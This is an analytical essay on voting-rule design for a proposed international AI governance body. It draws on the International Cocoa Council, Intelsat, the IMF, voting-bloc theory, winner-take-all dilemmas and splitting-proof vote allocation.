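A large exporter or importer that stays out of the cocoa agreement can delay it but may not be able to stop it. States can declare that they will apply the agreement provisionally before they ratify it, and these declarations count towards the thresholds for provisional entry into force. If the thresholds were not met by 1 August 2026, the governments that had ratified or agreed to provisional application could meet and put the agreement into force among themselves. If a later withdrawal takes membership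 below the thresholds, the council meets to decide what to do, and the agreement does not automatically end.

If an agreement took effect only once its members held a set share of total AI computing capacity, the United States, which has about three-quarters of it, could veto the agreement at any threshold above about 25%. Requiring a set number of states to ratify avoids this veto, but the agreement could then take effect without any major AI power. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, needs only five ratifications, three of them from the Council's own members.

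The right threshold depends on what members must give up. An agreement to report AI accidents could start with a few states, since they would lose little if others stayed out. States that agreed to pause development would need their main rivals to be bound too. A fallback like the cocoa agreement's would be risky for a pause, but founders could let the agreement's inspectors and technical staff start work before its limits applied.

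### How cocoa votes change with membership

Exporting countries share 1,000 votes in the International Cocoa Council, and importing countries share another 1,000, however many of them join. Each exporter gets 5 votes, and the rest are divided according to average exports over three years. Importers' votes are divided according to average imports, with a minimum of 5 for each country. No country may have more than 400. The council recalculates the votes every year and whenever the membership changes. The Official Journal of the European Union's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2010, as amended, 2022* (2026) contains these rules.

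If members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast by exporters and two-thirds of those cast by importers, so neither group can outvote the other. If three or fewer members of one group block a proposal, the council votes again within 48 hours, which gives them time to reconsider.

In October 2025, Côte d'Ivoire had 400 of the exporters' votes, enough for a veto when everyone votes. Among the importers, the European Union had 947 votes, Russia 34 and Switzerland 19. The Union could therefore meet the importers' requirement alone, partly because the United States and most other large importers were not members.

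New importers would reduce the Union's share only gradually. If the United States joined, it would get about 160 votes and the Union would still have about 790. Based on the import figures in the 2026 agreement, the Union would keep its two-thirds share until Canada, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, Singapore and China had joined as well.

An AI body could use the same structure to balance states that develop advanced AI against states that mainly use it. Each group would keep half of the votes even if few of its members joined, so a developer state that joined alone would control its group's entire half. Cocoa is also easier to measure than AI, because customs records show how much each country trades. States could disagree about whether renting computing power abroad made them developers or users.

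### How Intelsat changed its rules as it grew

Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, let the United States dominate at first but promised to renegotiate. The United States wanted a worldwide communications system quickly, while European governments wanted access to the technology and a say in running the system. Under the interim agreement of 1964 (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966), members' votes matched their investment quotas. The United States had 61% and the United Kingdom, the next largest member, had 8.4%.

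Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, the yes votes had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States therefore had a veto but could not pass these decisions alone. Even with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan, which had 8.5 points between them, it needed some European votes.

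If members could not agree on certain urgent matters within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points, which the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan exactly met. The European members could therefore delay such a decision for 60 days, but could not stop it if those three sided with the United States.

Each newcomer reduced the existing members' quotas in proportion. The agreement capped newcomers' combined original quotas at 17%, which kept the US share above about 50.6%. Because the number of votes required for important decisions was tied to the largest member's votes, the United States could not make those decisions alone even as membership grew. But growth did make it easier for the United States to find enough support. At first it needed about 32% of the other members' votes, but at the cap it would have needed only about 25%.

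The interim agreement took effect the day it opened for signature, after just two governments had signed. It required members to start designing permanent arrangements by 1969. The permanent agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), opened for signature in 1971 and took effect in February 1973.

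| | Interim rules, from 1964 | Permanent rules, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for votes | Agreed quotas, based on expected use | Actual use of the satellites |
| US share of votes | 61% at first, with a minimum of about 50.6% | No more than 40% |
| Important decisions | Largest member's votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 on some matters after 60 days | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four board members, or all board members except three |
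| Could the United States block them alone? | Yes | No |

The last change mattered as much as the cap. With 40% of the votes, the United States could prevent the others from reaching two-thirds, but any decision backed by all but three board members passed, whatever their share of the votes. The United States therefore needed at least three other members to join it in blocking a proposal. Each state also had one vote in a separate assembly, which considered general policy and decided on amendments.

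The United States could have kept the interim rules by refusing to ratify the permanent agreement. Those rules stayed in force until two-thirds of the interim members, holding two-thirds of the quotas, had ratified the agreement, and the United States held more than half of the quotas.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States made the trade because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink and because it cared most about early decisions, especially the choice of satellites that could serve developing countries. (Forethought gives the initial US share as 60.1%, but the treaty gives 61%, and its quotas add up to 100% only with that figure.) The interim agreement took two years to negotiate. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969.

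The staged design probably made it easier to sign an agreement quickly and to share control later. It contributed less to building the satellites, since the United States had the technology and money to build a system alone and had already ordered the first satellite. Members made most decisions unanimously, so the history provides little evidence of how the voting rules would have worked in a serious conflict.

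Forethought acknowledges that AGI would have much greater military importance than satellites, which would make governments less willing to share it. It also notes that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, particularly for advanced chips and the machines that make them. This would strengthen the allies' position at the start but might slow negotiations.

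The comparison is weakest on the promise to renegotiate. A leading state can more easily agree to give up control later if it expects its lead to shrink anyway. AGI could instead increase the lead of whoever developed it first, and the most important decisions might be made during the interim period. Forethought's later plan for an AGI project allows its interim treaty to last up to five years after AGI is developed. By then the United States might have much less reason to accept a smaller share of the votes, so its partners would be safer if the reduction took effect automatically, on a date or at a level of capability fixed in the first agreement.

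## What happens when only some members cast their votes as a bloc?

Members of a body can gain power without gaining votes by forming a bloc, in which they agree on a common position and cast all their votes for it. Bloc members usually gain at the expense of those outside, but if everyone joins a bloc, all of them can end up with less power than they started with.

### Nine equal voters

The statistician Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked through a committee of nine members with one vote each. Five votes carry a decision, and each member votes by tossing a fair coin. Without blocs, a member decides the outcome only if the other eight split four against four, which has a probability of

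$$\binom{8}{4}\frac{1}{2^8}=\frac{70}{256}\approx 0.273$$

Now suppose three members vote among themselves and then cast all three votes for the side that won. For one of them to decide the outcome, the other two must disagree, which happens half the time. The bloc's three votes must also be decisive, so two, three or four of the six outsiders must vote yes. That happens in 15 + 20 + 15 = 50 of 64 cases, so the chance for each bloc member is

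$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{50}{64}\approx 0.391$$

An outsider still needs the other eight votes to split evenly. Three of those votes always go together, so exactly one of the other five outsiders must side with the bloc while four oppose it. The chance of this is 5/32, or 0.156.

The outsiders can respond by forming blocs of their own. If all nine members form three blocs of three, a member decides the outcome when its two partners disagree and the other two blocs also disagree. The chance of this is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, which is less than the 0.273 each member had before any blocs formed.

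| Arrangement | Chance for a bloc member | Chance for an outsider | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | – | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| One bloc of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| One bloc of five | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 |
| Two blocs of three | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Three blocs of three | 0.25 | – | 0.25 |

Gelman compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all would do better if nobody acted selfishly.

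Every arrangement with blocs in the table has a lower average than the one without. Gelman and Katz (2001) proved in *How much does a vote count?* that this holds in general when members vote by coin toss and a simple majority decides. A member's chance of deciding the outcome is then twice its chance of being on the winning side, minus one. Simple majority voting always puts the larger camp on the winning side, so no other arrangement can have a higher average. A bloc can let the smaller camp win. With a bloc of five in the committee of nine, three members can decide the bloc's vote and so defeat the other six.

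Gelman found that the best size for a bloc in a body of $n$ members is about $1.4\sqrt{n}$ if nobody else has formed one. For the 38 founding members of WAICO, this would be about nine. If each member had one vote and 20 votes carried a proposal, voting as a bloc would raise each of the nine states' chance of deciding a vote from 13% to about 25%, and lower the chance for each of the other 29 to about 4%. A regional group could therefore gain a great deal of voting power while well short of a majority.

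### Which blocs last

Gelman suspected that blocs would keep forming and breaking up, because some group of members could always gain by rearranging them. But Felsenthal and Machover (2006) found in *Further Reflections on the Expediency and Stability of Alliances* that, under simple majority rule, a bloc can last if it contains just over half of the members.

In the committee of nine, any bloc of three to seven benefits its members, but only a bloc of five is stable. The outsiders can respond to a bloc of three or four by forming a larger one. In a bloc of six or seven, five members would gain by expelling the rest. Once five members have formed a bloc, the four outsiders have no power and cannot retaliate. Three of the five could raise their chance from 0.375 to 0.5 by forming a smaller bloc within the five, but the other two would then leave and could join the outsiders.

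A bloc with a bare majority is more dangerous to a new body than a small regional bloc, because small blocs provoke rival blocs that can take back some of their power. Under simple majority rule, a bloc of 20 among WAICO's 38 founders could control every decision, and as few as 11 of its members could determine how it voted.

### The rule inside the bloc

Whether a bloc benefits all its members depends on how they settle their common position. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, showed that a member's power equals its probability of deciding the bloc's position multiplied by the bloc's probability of deciding the final outcome.

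A bloc of two never makes both members more powerful. The bloc's chance of deciding the outcome is the sum of its members' separate chances. If the two have equal say, each gets half of that sum, which is no more than the stronger member had alone. If one member controls the bloc, the other has no power.

Blocs of three can benefit everyone in them. In the four-developer council, B, C and D have 60 votes together and can decide everything.

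| Arrangement | A's chance of deciding | B's | C's | D's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bloc | 5/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| B, C and D form a bloc with one vote each inside it | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B, C and D form a bloc with 30, 20 and 10 votes inside it and 31 needed | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

B, C and D all gain if they have equal votes inside the bloc. If they keep their council weights, C loses and would refuse to join. B and C must therefore give D an equal say, even though it has only 10 votes, because they are one vote short of a majority without it.

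A could try to break up the bloc by offering B a partnership in which both must agree before voting yes. B would still have a 1/2 chance of deciding the outcome, so a modest payment or access to A's computing capacity might be enough to persuade it to switch. The alliance against A would also be an agreement between competitors, which carries antitrust risks.

The distinction between a bloc's power and its members' power matters in real councils too. Felsenthal and Machover examined a hypothetical bloc of Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece in the 15-member Council of the European Union. Garrett and Tsebelis had asked why these countries would vote together, since their combined Banzhaf index would fall from 0.322 to 0.247. Felsenthal and Machover replied that the index measures shares of power, and that countries considering a bloc should look at their actual chances of deciding a vote. If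 any three of the four could set the bloc's position, each country would have a 13.3% chance, compared with 11.3% for Italy, 9.3% for Spain, and 5.9% each for Portugal and Greece when acting alone.

A bloc of Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg would have had slightly more power than the three countries had in total when voting separately. But every internal rule would have left at least one of them weaker. Members of an AI body would face the same problem if one large state tried to form a bloc with two much smaller ones.

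### Like-minded members and higher quotas

Gelman found that members who nearly always agree do not increase their voting power by forming a bloc. A member can change the bloc's position only when its partners are divided, which seldom happens among close allies. Three members with equal votes in a large body all gain from forming a bloc if each has between a 21% and a 79% chance of voting yes on a given question. The largest gains therefore go to members who often disagree, but these members must also vote against their own wishes most often.

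Like-minded members may still form a bloc to share information, bargain for other things or stop one another from defecting. Voting power explains only part of what real alliances do. Felsenthal and Machover re-examined 77 governing coalitions in parliaments and found that in 70 of them, at least one party had less power than it would have had without an alliance. In 51, the largest party had complete control. They suggested that voting power might matter more in international organisations, where members are free not to form alliances, but noted that such alliances are often tacit and hard to detect.

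Blocs do not always harm outsiders when a decision needs more than a simple majority. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of five equal members and a quota of four, where each member has a 1/4 chance of deciding the outcome. If three members form a bloc that votes by internal majority, each bloc member's chance rises to 3/8 and each outsider's stays at 1/4. Before the bloc formed, an outsider decided the outcome when exactly three of the other four members voted yes. Now an outsider decides it when the bloc votes yes and the other outsider votes no, which is equally likely.

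A Benelux bloc that voted by internal majority would likewise have left no member of the 1958 Council with less power. Luxembourg would have gained power, Belgium and the Netherlands would have kept theirs, and France, Germany and Italy would each have seen their chance of deciding a vote rise from 5/16 to 3/8.

Under unanimity, outsiders gain even more than the bloc's members. If four developers had to agree on everything, each would have a 1/8 chance of deciding the outcome. A three-member bloc with internal majority rule would raise this to 1/4 for its members and 1/2 for the fourth developer. It would also raise the share of proposals that pass from 1/16 to 1/4. But each bloc member would give up its veto, which a state might not accept if the vote were on a pause in AI development or an inspection of its data centres.

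### The winner-take-all dilemma

Many members of international bodies already vote as blocs. A state with 10 votes usually casts them all the same way even if its people are divided 60% to 40%, though it could cast 6 for and 4 against. In *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma*, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022) asked which practice states, parties and other groups would choose, and whether their choices would serve them well.

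In their model, $n$ groups vote on a yes-or-no question, and group $i$ has $w_i$ votes. The margin $\theta_i$ is the share of its people in favour minus the share against, so it runs from −1 to 1. Each group chooses a rule $\phi_i$ that turns this margin into votes. If $\phi_i(\theta_i)=0.2$, the group casts 60% of its votes for yes and 40% for no. The decision is

$$d=\operatorname{sgn}\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(\theta_i)$$

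where $d=1$ means yes, $d=-1$ means no, and a coin toss breaks ties. Under the winner-take-all rule, a group casts every vote for the side its majority prefers. Under the proportional rule, $\phi_i(\theta_i)=\theta_i$.

A person gets a payoff of 1 if the decision matches their wishes and −1 if it does not. A group's payoff is the average for its people, $\mathbb{E}[\theta_i d]$, and the group chooses its rule before it knows what they will want. Kikuchi and Koriyama assume that the groups' margins vary continuously and can occur in any combination, although they may be biased or correlated. They also assume that every group has less than half of the total votes.

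Under these assumptions, Kikuchi and Koriyama proved that the groups face a prisoner's dilemma:

- Winner-take-all is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other rule ever serves a group better, whatever rules the others use, and each alternative sometimes serves it worse.
- If every group uses winner-take-all, there is another combination of rules that would make every group better off.

Winner-take-all is dominant because extra yes votes can only make a yes more likely. If most of a group's people want yes, casting some of its votes for no can never help them on average. When the other groups' votes could add up to any total, each vote not cast for the majority's side has some chance of changing the result.

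To prove that winner-take-all is inefficient, Kikuchi and Koriyama first identify every efficient way of deciding. An efficient rule must maximise some weighted sum of the groups' payoffs, with weights $\lambda_i$ of at least zero. That sum is

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_i d]=\mathbb{E}\Big[d\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big]$$

It is largest when $d$ always has the same sign as $\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$. Efficient decisions must therefore depend on the size of each group's margin as well as on which side has the majority.

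Suppose winner-take-all satisfied this condition. Since no group can decide alone, at least two groups would have positive weights. If the first of these is almost unanimously in favour, the second very slightly against and all the others almost evenly divided, the efficient decision is yes. If the first is instead only slightly in favour and the second almost unanimously against, the efficient decision is no. Each group's majority is on the same side in both cases, so winner-take-all produces the same result in both and cannot be efficient.

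### What dividing votes would gain

Switching from winner-take-all to proportional voting can leave some members worse off, even when another rule would benefit everyone. Kikuchi and Koriyama give an example in which Florida and New York have 29 votes each and Wyoming has 3. Any two states form a majority, so under winner-take-all each state's payoff is 0.25. If all three divide their votes proportionally, the payoff rises to 0.332 for the two large states but falls to 0.034 for Wyoming. All three could get 0.271 by casting votes in proportion to their margins and scaling them down so that the states counted equally.

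The same happens in the four-developer council. A company has no citizens, but $\theta_i$ can also stand for how strongly it wants a proposal to pass or fail. Suppose each developer's $\theta_i$ is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, independently of the others. A developer that always got its way would have an average payoff of 0.5.

| How the developers vote | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
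| All four cast all their votes one way | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.063 |
| Only A divides its votes in proportion to its preference | 0.219 | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.063 |
| All four divide their votes in proportion | 0.362 | 0.244 | 0.161 | 0.079 |
| All four divide them, with maximum net votes scaled to 32, 20, 20 and 8 | 0.367 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.079 |

If only A divides its votes, it loses 30% of its payoff and B gains. If everyone divides them in proportion, C does worse than before and the other three gain, because B's extra 10 votes now give it an advantage over C. Everyone can gain if B gives up enough of that advantage, as it does in the last row. The developers would therefore have to negotiate both whether and how to divide their votes.

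Proportional voting looks better in larger bodies. Kikuchi and Koriyama showed that with enough groups, it gives every group a higher payoff than any other rule they could all use. This result needs stronger assumptions, namely that the groups' margins are independent and come from the same distribution, which favours neither yes nor no, and that the groups' weights stay within fixed limits as the number of groups grows. A group's payoff is then roughly proportional to its weight multiplied by the correlation between its margin and the votes it casts. This correlation is 1 under the proportional rule and, if all margins are equally likely, about 0.87 under winner-take-all, so winner-take-all lowers each group's payoff by about 13%.

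They also simulated ten billion elections in the US Electoral College, where states have between 3 and 55 votes for president and almost all use winner-take-all. Compared with the current system, proportional voting would raise payoffs by about 17% in the smallest states and 11% in California, the largest. These figures assume that every margin is equally likely in every state, which is suitable for judging the rules themselves but does not describe actual American politics.

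The history of the Electoral College fits the theory. States used various methods in early elections, but by 1832 they had converged on winner-take-all. In 2004, Colorado's voters rejected a proposal to divide the state's electoral votes proportionally, with 34.1% in favour. Only Maine and Nebraska divide theirs, partly by congressional district.

### Compacts that only some states join

States can also coordinate by agreeing to follow a shared popular vote. In *Exploring the Effects on the Electoral College*, de Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues (2018) compared two such agreements in a simplified union of equal states. Under both, members cast all their votes for the candidate who wins the most popular votes, counted across the member states in a regional compact and across the whole country in a national compact. Both agreements take effect as soon as members sign.

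Kikuchi and Koriyama report that as a regional compact grows, its members' welfare rises at first and then falls, while outsiders' welfare falls steadily. Total welfare is lower than without a compact unless more than about 64% of states join. As a national compact grows, total welfare rises, and even most outsiders benefit.

A short calculation shows where the 64% comes from. Suppose there are many equal states whose citizens vote by coin toss. Let a direct national vote have a welfare score of 1. When every state uses winner-take-all, the score is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, because a narrow majority in a state counts as much as a large one.

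A regional compact that includes a share $x$ of the states has a score of about $\sqrt{x}$. In a large union it nearly always settles the result, even with well under half of the states, because the outsiders' votes mostly cancel out. The result then reflects only the opinions of the members' citizens. The compact is better than ordinary winner-take-all if

$$\sqrt{x}>\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad x>\frac{2}{\pi}\approx 0.64$$

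A national compact avoids this loss because its members vote for whoever wins the national popular vote, which includes the votes of non-members' citizens. Once the compact is large enough to settle the result, the candidate with the most votes nationwide wins.

The 64% threshold depends on how opinion varies. If every margin between −1 and 1 is equally likely, as in the Electoral College simulation, winner-take-all scores about 0.87 and the same calculation gives a threshold of 75%. In an AI body of 38 equal states, a regional group would need about 25 members under the 64% threshold, or 29 under the 75% threshold, before its pooled vote benefited the union as a whole. A group of only 20 could already control decisions.

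### Could members enforce a promise to divide their votes?

A member that promises to divide its votes will be tempted to break the promise whenever a vote matters to it. In the four-developer council, C would get 0.161 if every member divided its votes in proportion, but 0.236 if C alone cast its votes as a bloc.

One answer is a conditional commitment, which binds members only once enough others have made it. US states have done this with the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Popular Vote (NPV) Initiative* explains that each state pledges to award all its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if the compact takes effect, which requires states with 270 of the 538 electoral votes to join. By November 2026, 18 states and the District of Columbia had joined, with 222 votes, according to Electoral Vote Map's *What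 Is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact?* (2019, since updated).

The threshold protects early members from the loss that A suffers when it divides its votes alone. It also prevents outsiders from changing the result, because members with 270 votes can elect the president by themselves. A promise to divide votes, however, would have to cover every member, because if only A, B and D divided theirs, C could exploit them. States that want decisions to reflect opinion across the whole union would therefore do better to copy the American compact and pledge all their votes to the side with the most support overall.

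Such a pledge still needs enforcement. A state whose preferred candidate has lost the national vote has a strong reason to withdraw before casting its electoral votes. The compact delays the effect of withdrawals made in the last six months of a presidential term, but nobody has tested this in court. NPR's *Virginia joins a national effort* (2026) reported that legal challenges were likely if the compact reached 270 electoral votes. Langsam (2025) discusses one objection, that the compact would violate the part of the US Constitution that governs agreements between states. An international body would have weaker courts, or none, to hold its members to a similar promise.

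A charter could remove the temptation to vote as a bloc by automatically counting each delegate's vote separately. Each state might send several delegates, chosen in proportion to the parties in its parliament, so its government would have no block of votes to cast. But parties can discipline their delegates, and Kikuchi and Koriyama treat party discipline as another form of winner-take-all, so new blocs might form along party lines. Secret ballots would make it harder for either governments or parties to discipline delegates, but they would also prevent the public at home from seeing how each delegate voted.

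A council of developers has no popular vote to count. Only C knows how strongly it wants a proposal to pass, and if votes depended on strength of preference, C would always report the maximum. Kikuchi and Koriyama proved more generally that when strength of preference is private, the only efficient rule that gives members no reason to misreport it lets a single member decide everything.

Developers could enforce limits on blocs more easily than promises to divide votes. The charter could require members to disclose voting agreements and could suspend the votes of any member that concealed one. These rules would work against written contracts and common ownership, but not against an informal understanding between B, C and D, whose votes would look the same as those of three companies that happened to agree. A higher quota would work without anyone having to detect the bloc. If decisions required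 61 votes, the 60 votes of B, C and D would no longer be enough to control the council, although A would gain a veto.

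## When does dividing into several members bring more votes?

An actor that splits into several members can change its total number of votes, whereas members that form a bloc only combine votes they already have. Whether the actor gains votes depends on the allocation rule, the formula that turns a measure such as population, money or computing capacity into votes.

Suppose A, B, C and D have 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of computing capacity, and A divides its capacity equally among four subsidiaries that each take a seat. If every member has one vote, A now has four votes instead of one. If members have one vote for each unit of capacity, A has 40 votes whether or not it splits. An allocation rule is splitting-proof if no actor can gain votes by splitting.

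These calculations assume that the body admits all the new members and treats each as independent. They count only votes, and extra votes do not always bring extra power.

### Why votes must be proportional to size

Suppose a member of size $x$ receives $f(x)$ votes, whoever else has joined. The only rule that never rewards either splitting or merging gives votes in strict proportion to size. The argument has five steps:

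1. Splitting never pays if two members of sizes $x$ and $y$ never have more votes between them than one member of size $x+y$. This means $f(x)+f(y)\le f(x+y)$ for all sizes.
2. Merging never pays if the opposite holds, so that $f(x+y)\le f(x)+f(y)$.
3. A rule that meets both conditions must satisfy $f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)$.
4. Applying this equation repeatedly to $k$ equal parts gives $f(kx)=k\,f(x)$, and therefore $f(x/k)=f(x)/k$. A member half the size of another has half the votes, and the same goes for every other fraction.
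5. Nobody has a negative number of votes, so by step 3 a larger member never has fewer votes than a smaller one. A size that is not an exact fraction of another lies between two fractions that can be as close together as we like, which leaves only one possible value for its votes. The rule is therefore $f(x)=cx$ for some constant $c$.

The last step assumes that votes are never negative. Some rules satisfy step 3 without being proportional, but all of them would give some members negative votes.

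Founders can often tell whether a rule favours splitting or merging by comparing members' votes per unit of size. Splitting brings more votes when larger members get fewer votes per unit, and merging does when they get more. Any rule designed to favour small members therefore gives a large actor a reason to appear as several small ones.

### Square-root votes

Square-root rules, which aim to give citizens of large and small countries equal influence, show how large the reward for splitting can be. As one member, A has $\sqrt{40}\approx 6.3$ votes out of 19.4, or 32.5%. As four members of size 10, it has $4\sqrt{10}\approx 12.6$ votes out of 25.8, or 49.1%. In general, an actor of size $x$ that divides into $k$ equal parts has

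$$k\sqrt{\frac{x}{k}}=\sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{x}$$

votes, so its votes grow by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. Four parts double them and nine parts triple them. A fifth subsidiary would give A 51.9% of the votes, an outright majority.

Every developer has the same incentive. If the smallest permitted member has 10 units and everyone splits as far as possible, the council has ten equal members. A then controls 40% of the votes, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%, as under a proportional rule. D, which cannot split, falls from 16.3% to 10%, because the square-root rule protects small members only if large ones do not split.

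Other rules that compress differences in size have the same weakness. If a member of size $x$ gets votes proportional to $x^a$, splitting into $k$ equal parts multiplies its total votes by $k^{1-a}$. Kurz and colleagues found that the weights the Council of the European Union used before its 2017 reform were roughly proportional to population raised to the power 0.47. If a formula with that exponent had set the weights, a state that divided into two equal halves would have gained 44% more votes. But governments had negotiated the weights, so a state that split would have had to negotiate again.

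### Equal votes, caps and size bands

The table compares A's share of the votes under eight rules. The other three developers do not split.

| Allocation rule | A as one member | A as two members of size 20 | A as four members of size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per unit of size | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Square root of size | 32.5% | 40.6% | 49.1% |
| One vote per member | 25% | 40% | 57.1% |
| 10 basic votes per member, plus one per unit | 35.7% | 40% | 47.1% |
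| 40 basic votes shared equally by all members, plus one per unit | 35.7% | 40% | 44.9% |
| One vote per unit, up to 25 | 31.3% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| 1 vote below size 15, 3 votes from 15 to 34, 4 votes from 35 | 36.4% | 46.2% | 36.4% |
| Square of size | 53.3% | 36.4% | 22.2% |

Splitting brings the most extra votes under equal voting, because each new member gets a full vote however small it is. Splitting also helps in any part of a voting rule that counts members. A state that split in two would gain nothing in the population test of a double majority, but it would count twice in the test that requires a majority of states. In Forethought's proposed AGI project, splitting would not increase a founder's equity, but it could give that founder more votes toward the required two-thirds of founding members, if all the parts counted as founders.

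When votes are capped, splitting gains votes only for actors above the cap, and further splitting gains nothing once every part fits under it. With a cap of 25, A can keep all its votes by splitting into two members. Its share then rises to 42.1%, more than it would be without a cap, because B is still capped. A cap meant to restrain the largest developer could therefore increase its share if it split and its rivals did not.

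Under the International Cocoa Council's rules, Côte d'Ivoire would gain votes if it could become two members. Each would receive the 5 initial votes given to every exporter, and their combined total could exceed the 400-vote cap that Côte d'Ivoire has reached.

Size bands can reward both splitting and merging, depending on where the boundaries fall. With the bands in the table, A gains two votes by dividing into halves but none by dividing into quarters. It would gain more by dividing into two members of size 15 and one of size 10, which would have 7 votes between them, half of the total. Two separate developers of size 10 would have 2 votes between them, but 3 if they merged. The lowest band can also be abused if it has no minimum size, since A could create eight members of size 5 and have 8 votes.

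Rules that favour large members encourage merging instead. If votes are proportional to the square of size, C and D have 16.7% of the votes as separate members and 26.5% after a merger. A minimum size for voting has a similar effect. If developers with fewer than 15 units had no votes, D's capacity would count towards votes only if D merged with another developer.

### Basic votes in the IMF

Many international bodies give every member a fixed number $b$ of basic votes, so that small members have some say, and distribute the rest in proportion to size. A member of size $x$ then has $b+cx$ votes, where $c$ is the number of votes per unit of size. An actor that divides into $k$ members gains $(k-1)b$ votes, however it divides its size among them.

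The US Electoral College works roughly this way. Kurz and colleagues describe each state as having two votes plus a number proportional to its population. If California became two states, the two would together have about two more votes than California has now.

Under its previous rule, the IMF gave each member 250 basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the IMF's reserve currency) of its financial subscription. A text from the Parliament of Australia sets out both this rule and the current one. Under the previous rule, an actor would have gained 250 votes for each extra member it controlled, the same number as from adding 25 million SDRs to its subscription.

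In 2008 the IMF proposed to increase basic votes and keep them at a constant share of the total, partly to give low-income countries more of a voice. The amended rule, which the Irish Statute Book reproduces, divides 5.502% of all votes equally among the members. Apart from rounding, a member's share of the votes is now

$$v_i=\frac{0.05502}{n}+0.94498\,s_i$$

where $n$ is the number of members and $s_i$ is member $i$'s share of all subscriptions.

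With 191 members in the IMF, each member's basic votes are about 0.029% of the total. If the United States split into two members with the same total subscription, its share would rise only from 16.49% to 16.52%. Even as 50 members, it would have about 17.6%. Splitting can never add more than 5.502 percentage points, because basic votes are fixed at that share of the total. A similar limit applies to the reserved equity in Forethought's proposed AGI project, because half of it would be divided equally among countries in good standing.

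The gain matters far more to a small member. Almost all the votes of a country with a negligible subscription are basic votes, so splitting in two would nearly double its total.

The formula that guides the size of subscriptions also slightly rewards splitting. According to Forethought, it combines a country's GDP, openness, economic variability and reserves, then applies a compression factor of 0.95. This factor is an exponent, so two equal halves would together score about 3.5% more than the whole, even if nothing else changed. Openness and variability would add to this gain. Openness counts payments to and from other countries, so it would begin to include trade between the two halves. Variability is a standard deviation, and the standard deviations of two parts always add up to at least that of the whole.

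The formula gives countries an incentive to split, but a country could not gain the extra votes simply by declaring itself to be two, because other members can refuse to grant them. Under the IMF's *Articles of Agreement*, the Board of Governors sets the terms on which new members join, and any change in subscriptions needs 85% of the votes.

### Moving size between existing members

An actor that already controls several members may be able to gain votes by moving capacity between them, without creating a new member. Suppose A has two subsidiaries on the council, with 30 and 10 units of capacity. Under the square-root rule, they have a total of about 8.6 votes. If A moves 10 units from the larger to the smaller, the total rises to about 8.9. Under a cap of 25 votes per member, the same transfer raises their total from 35 to 40.

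Basic votes do not have this weakness. If each member has 10 basic votes plus one per unit, A's two subsidiaries have 60 votes however A divides its capacity between them. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005) showed in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* that, under several further conditions, the only rules that never reward this kind of transfer are mixtures of equal and proportional shares, which is the form the IMF's rule takes.

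A body with a closed list of members could therefore use basic votes without giving actors a reason to rearrange their assets. A square-root rule would still be open to manipulation in such a body if one actor controlled at least two members.

### Dividing a fixed total of votes

In many bodies, a member's votes depend on the other members' sizes as well as its own. The cocoa council, for example, always divides 1,000 votes among its exporters. This raises the question of whether a more complicated rule that takes account of the whole membership could resist splitting without being proportional. Economists have studied the same question about dividing a bankrupt company's assets among its creditors, where the assets correspond to the votes and the debts to the members' sizes.

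A creditor might try to recover more by dividing its claim among several companies or merging it with someone else's. *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (O'Neill, 1980) began the modern study of such problems. It showed that proportional division is the only rule that prevents gains from both tactics and meets four other conditions: it distributes the whole amount, does not depend on claimants' names, responds smoothly to changes in claims, and is unaffected by people who claim nothing.

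Later researchers needed fewer conditions. Ju and colleagues credit Youngsub Chun with showing that the condition about people with no claim was unnecessary. M. Angeles de Frutos then replaced the conditions on names and smoothness with the requirement that nobody receive a negative amount. Ju and colleagues showed that it is enough to rule out gains and losses when two claimants merge or one splits into two.

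Their theorem covers any set of at least three potential claimants. If the rule applies to one division of a total claim, it must also apply to every other division of the same total among any finite group of them. Let $c_i$ be claimant $i$'s claim, $C>0$ the total of all claims and $E>0$ the amount to divide. The rule gives every claimant

$$x_i=\frac{c_i}{C}\,E$$

if and only if it meets three conditions:

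- When two claimants merge into one with their combined claim, the merged claimant receives exactly what the two received separately. The same holds in reverse when one claimant splits into two.
- The awards add up to $E$.
- No award is negative.

For simplicity, we assume the first condition applies to groups of any size. If everyone except A merges, their combined award stays the same, and so does the amount left for A. A's award therefore depends on its own claim and the two totals, but not on how the others divide their claims.

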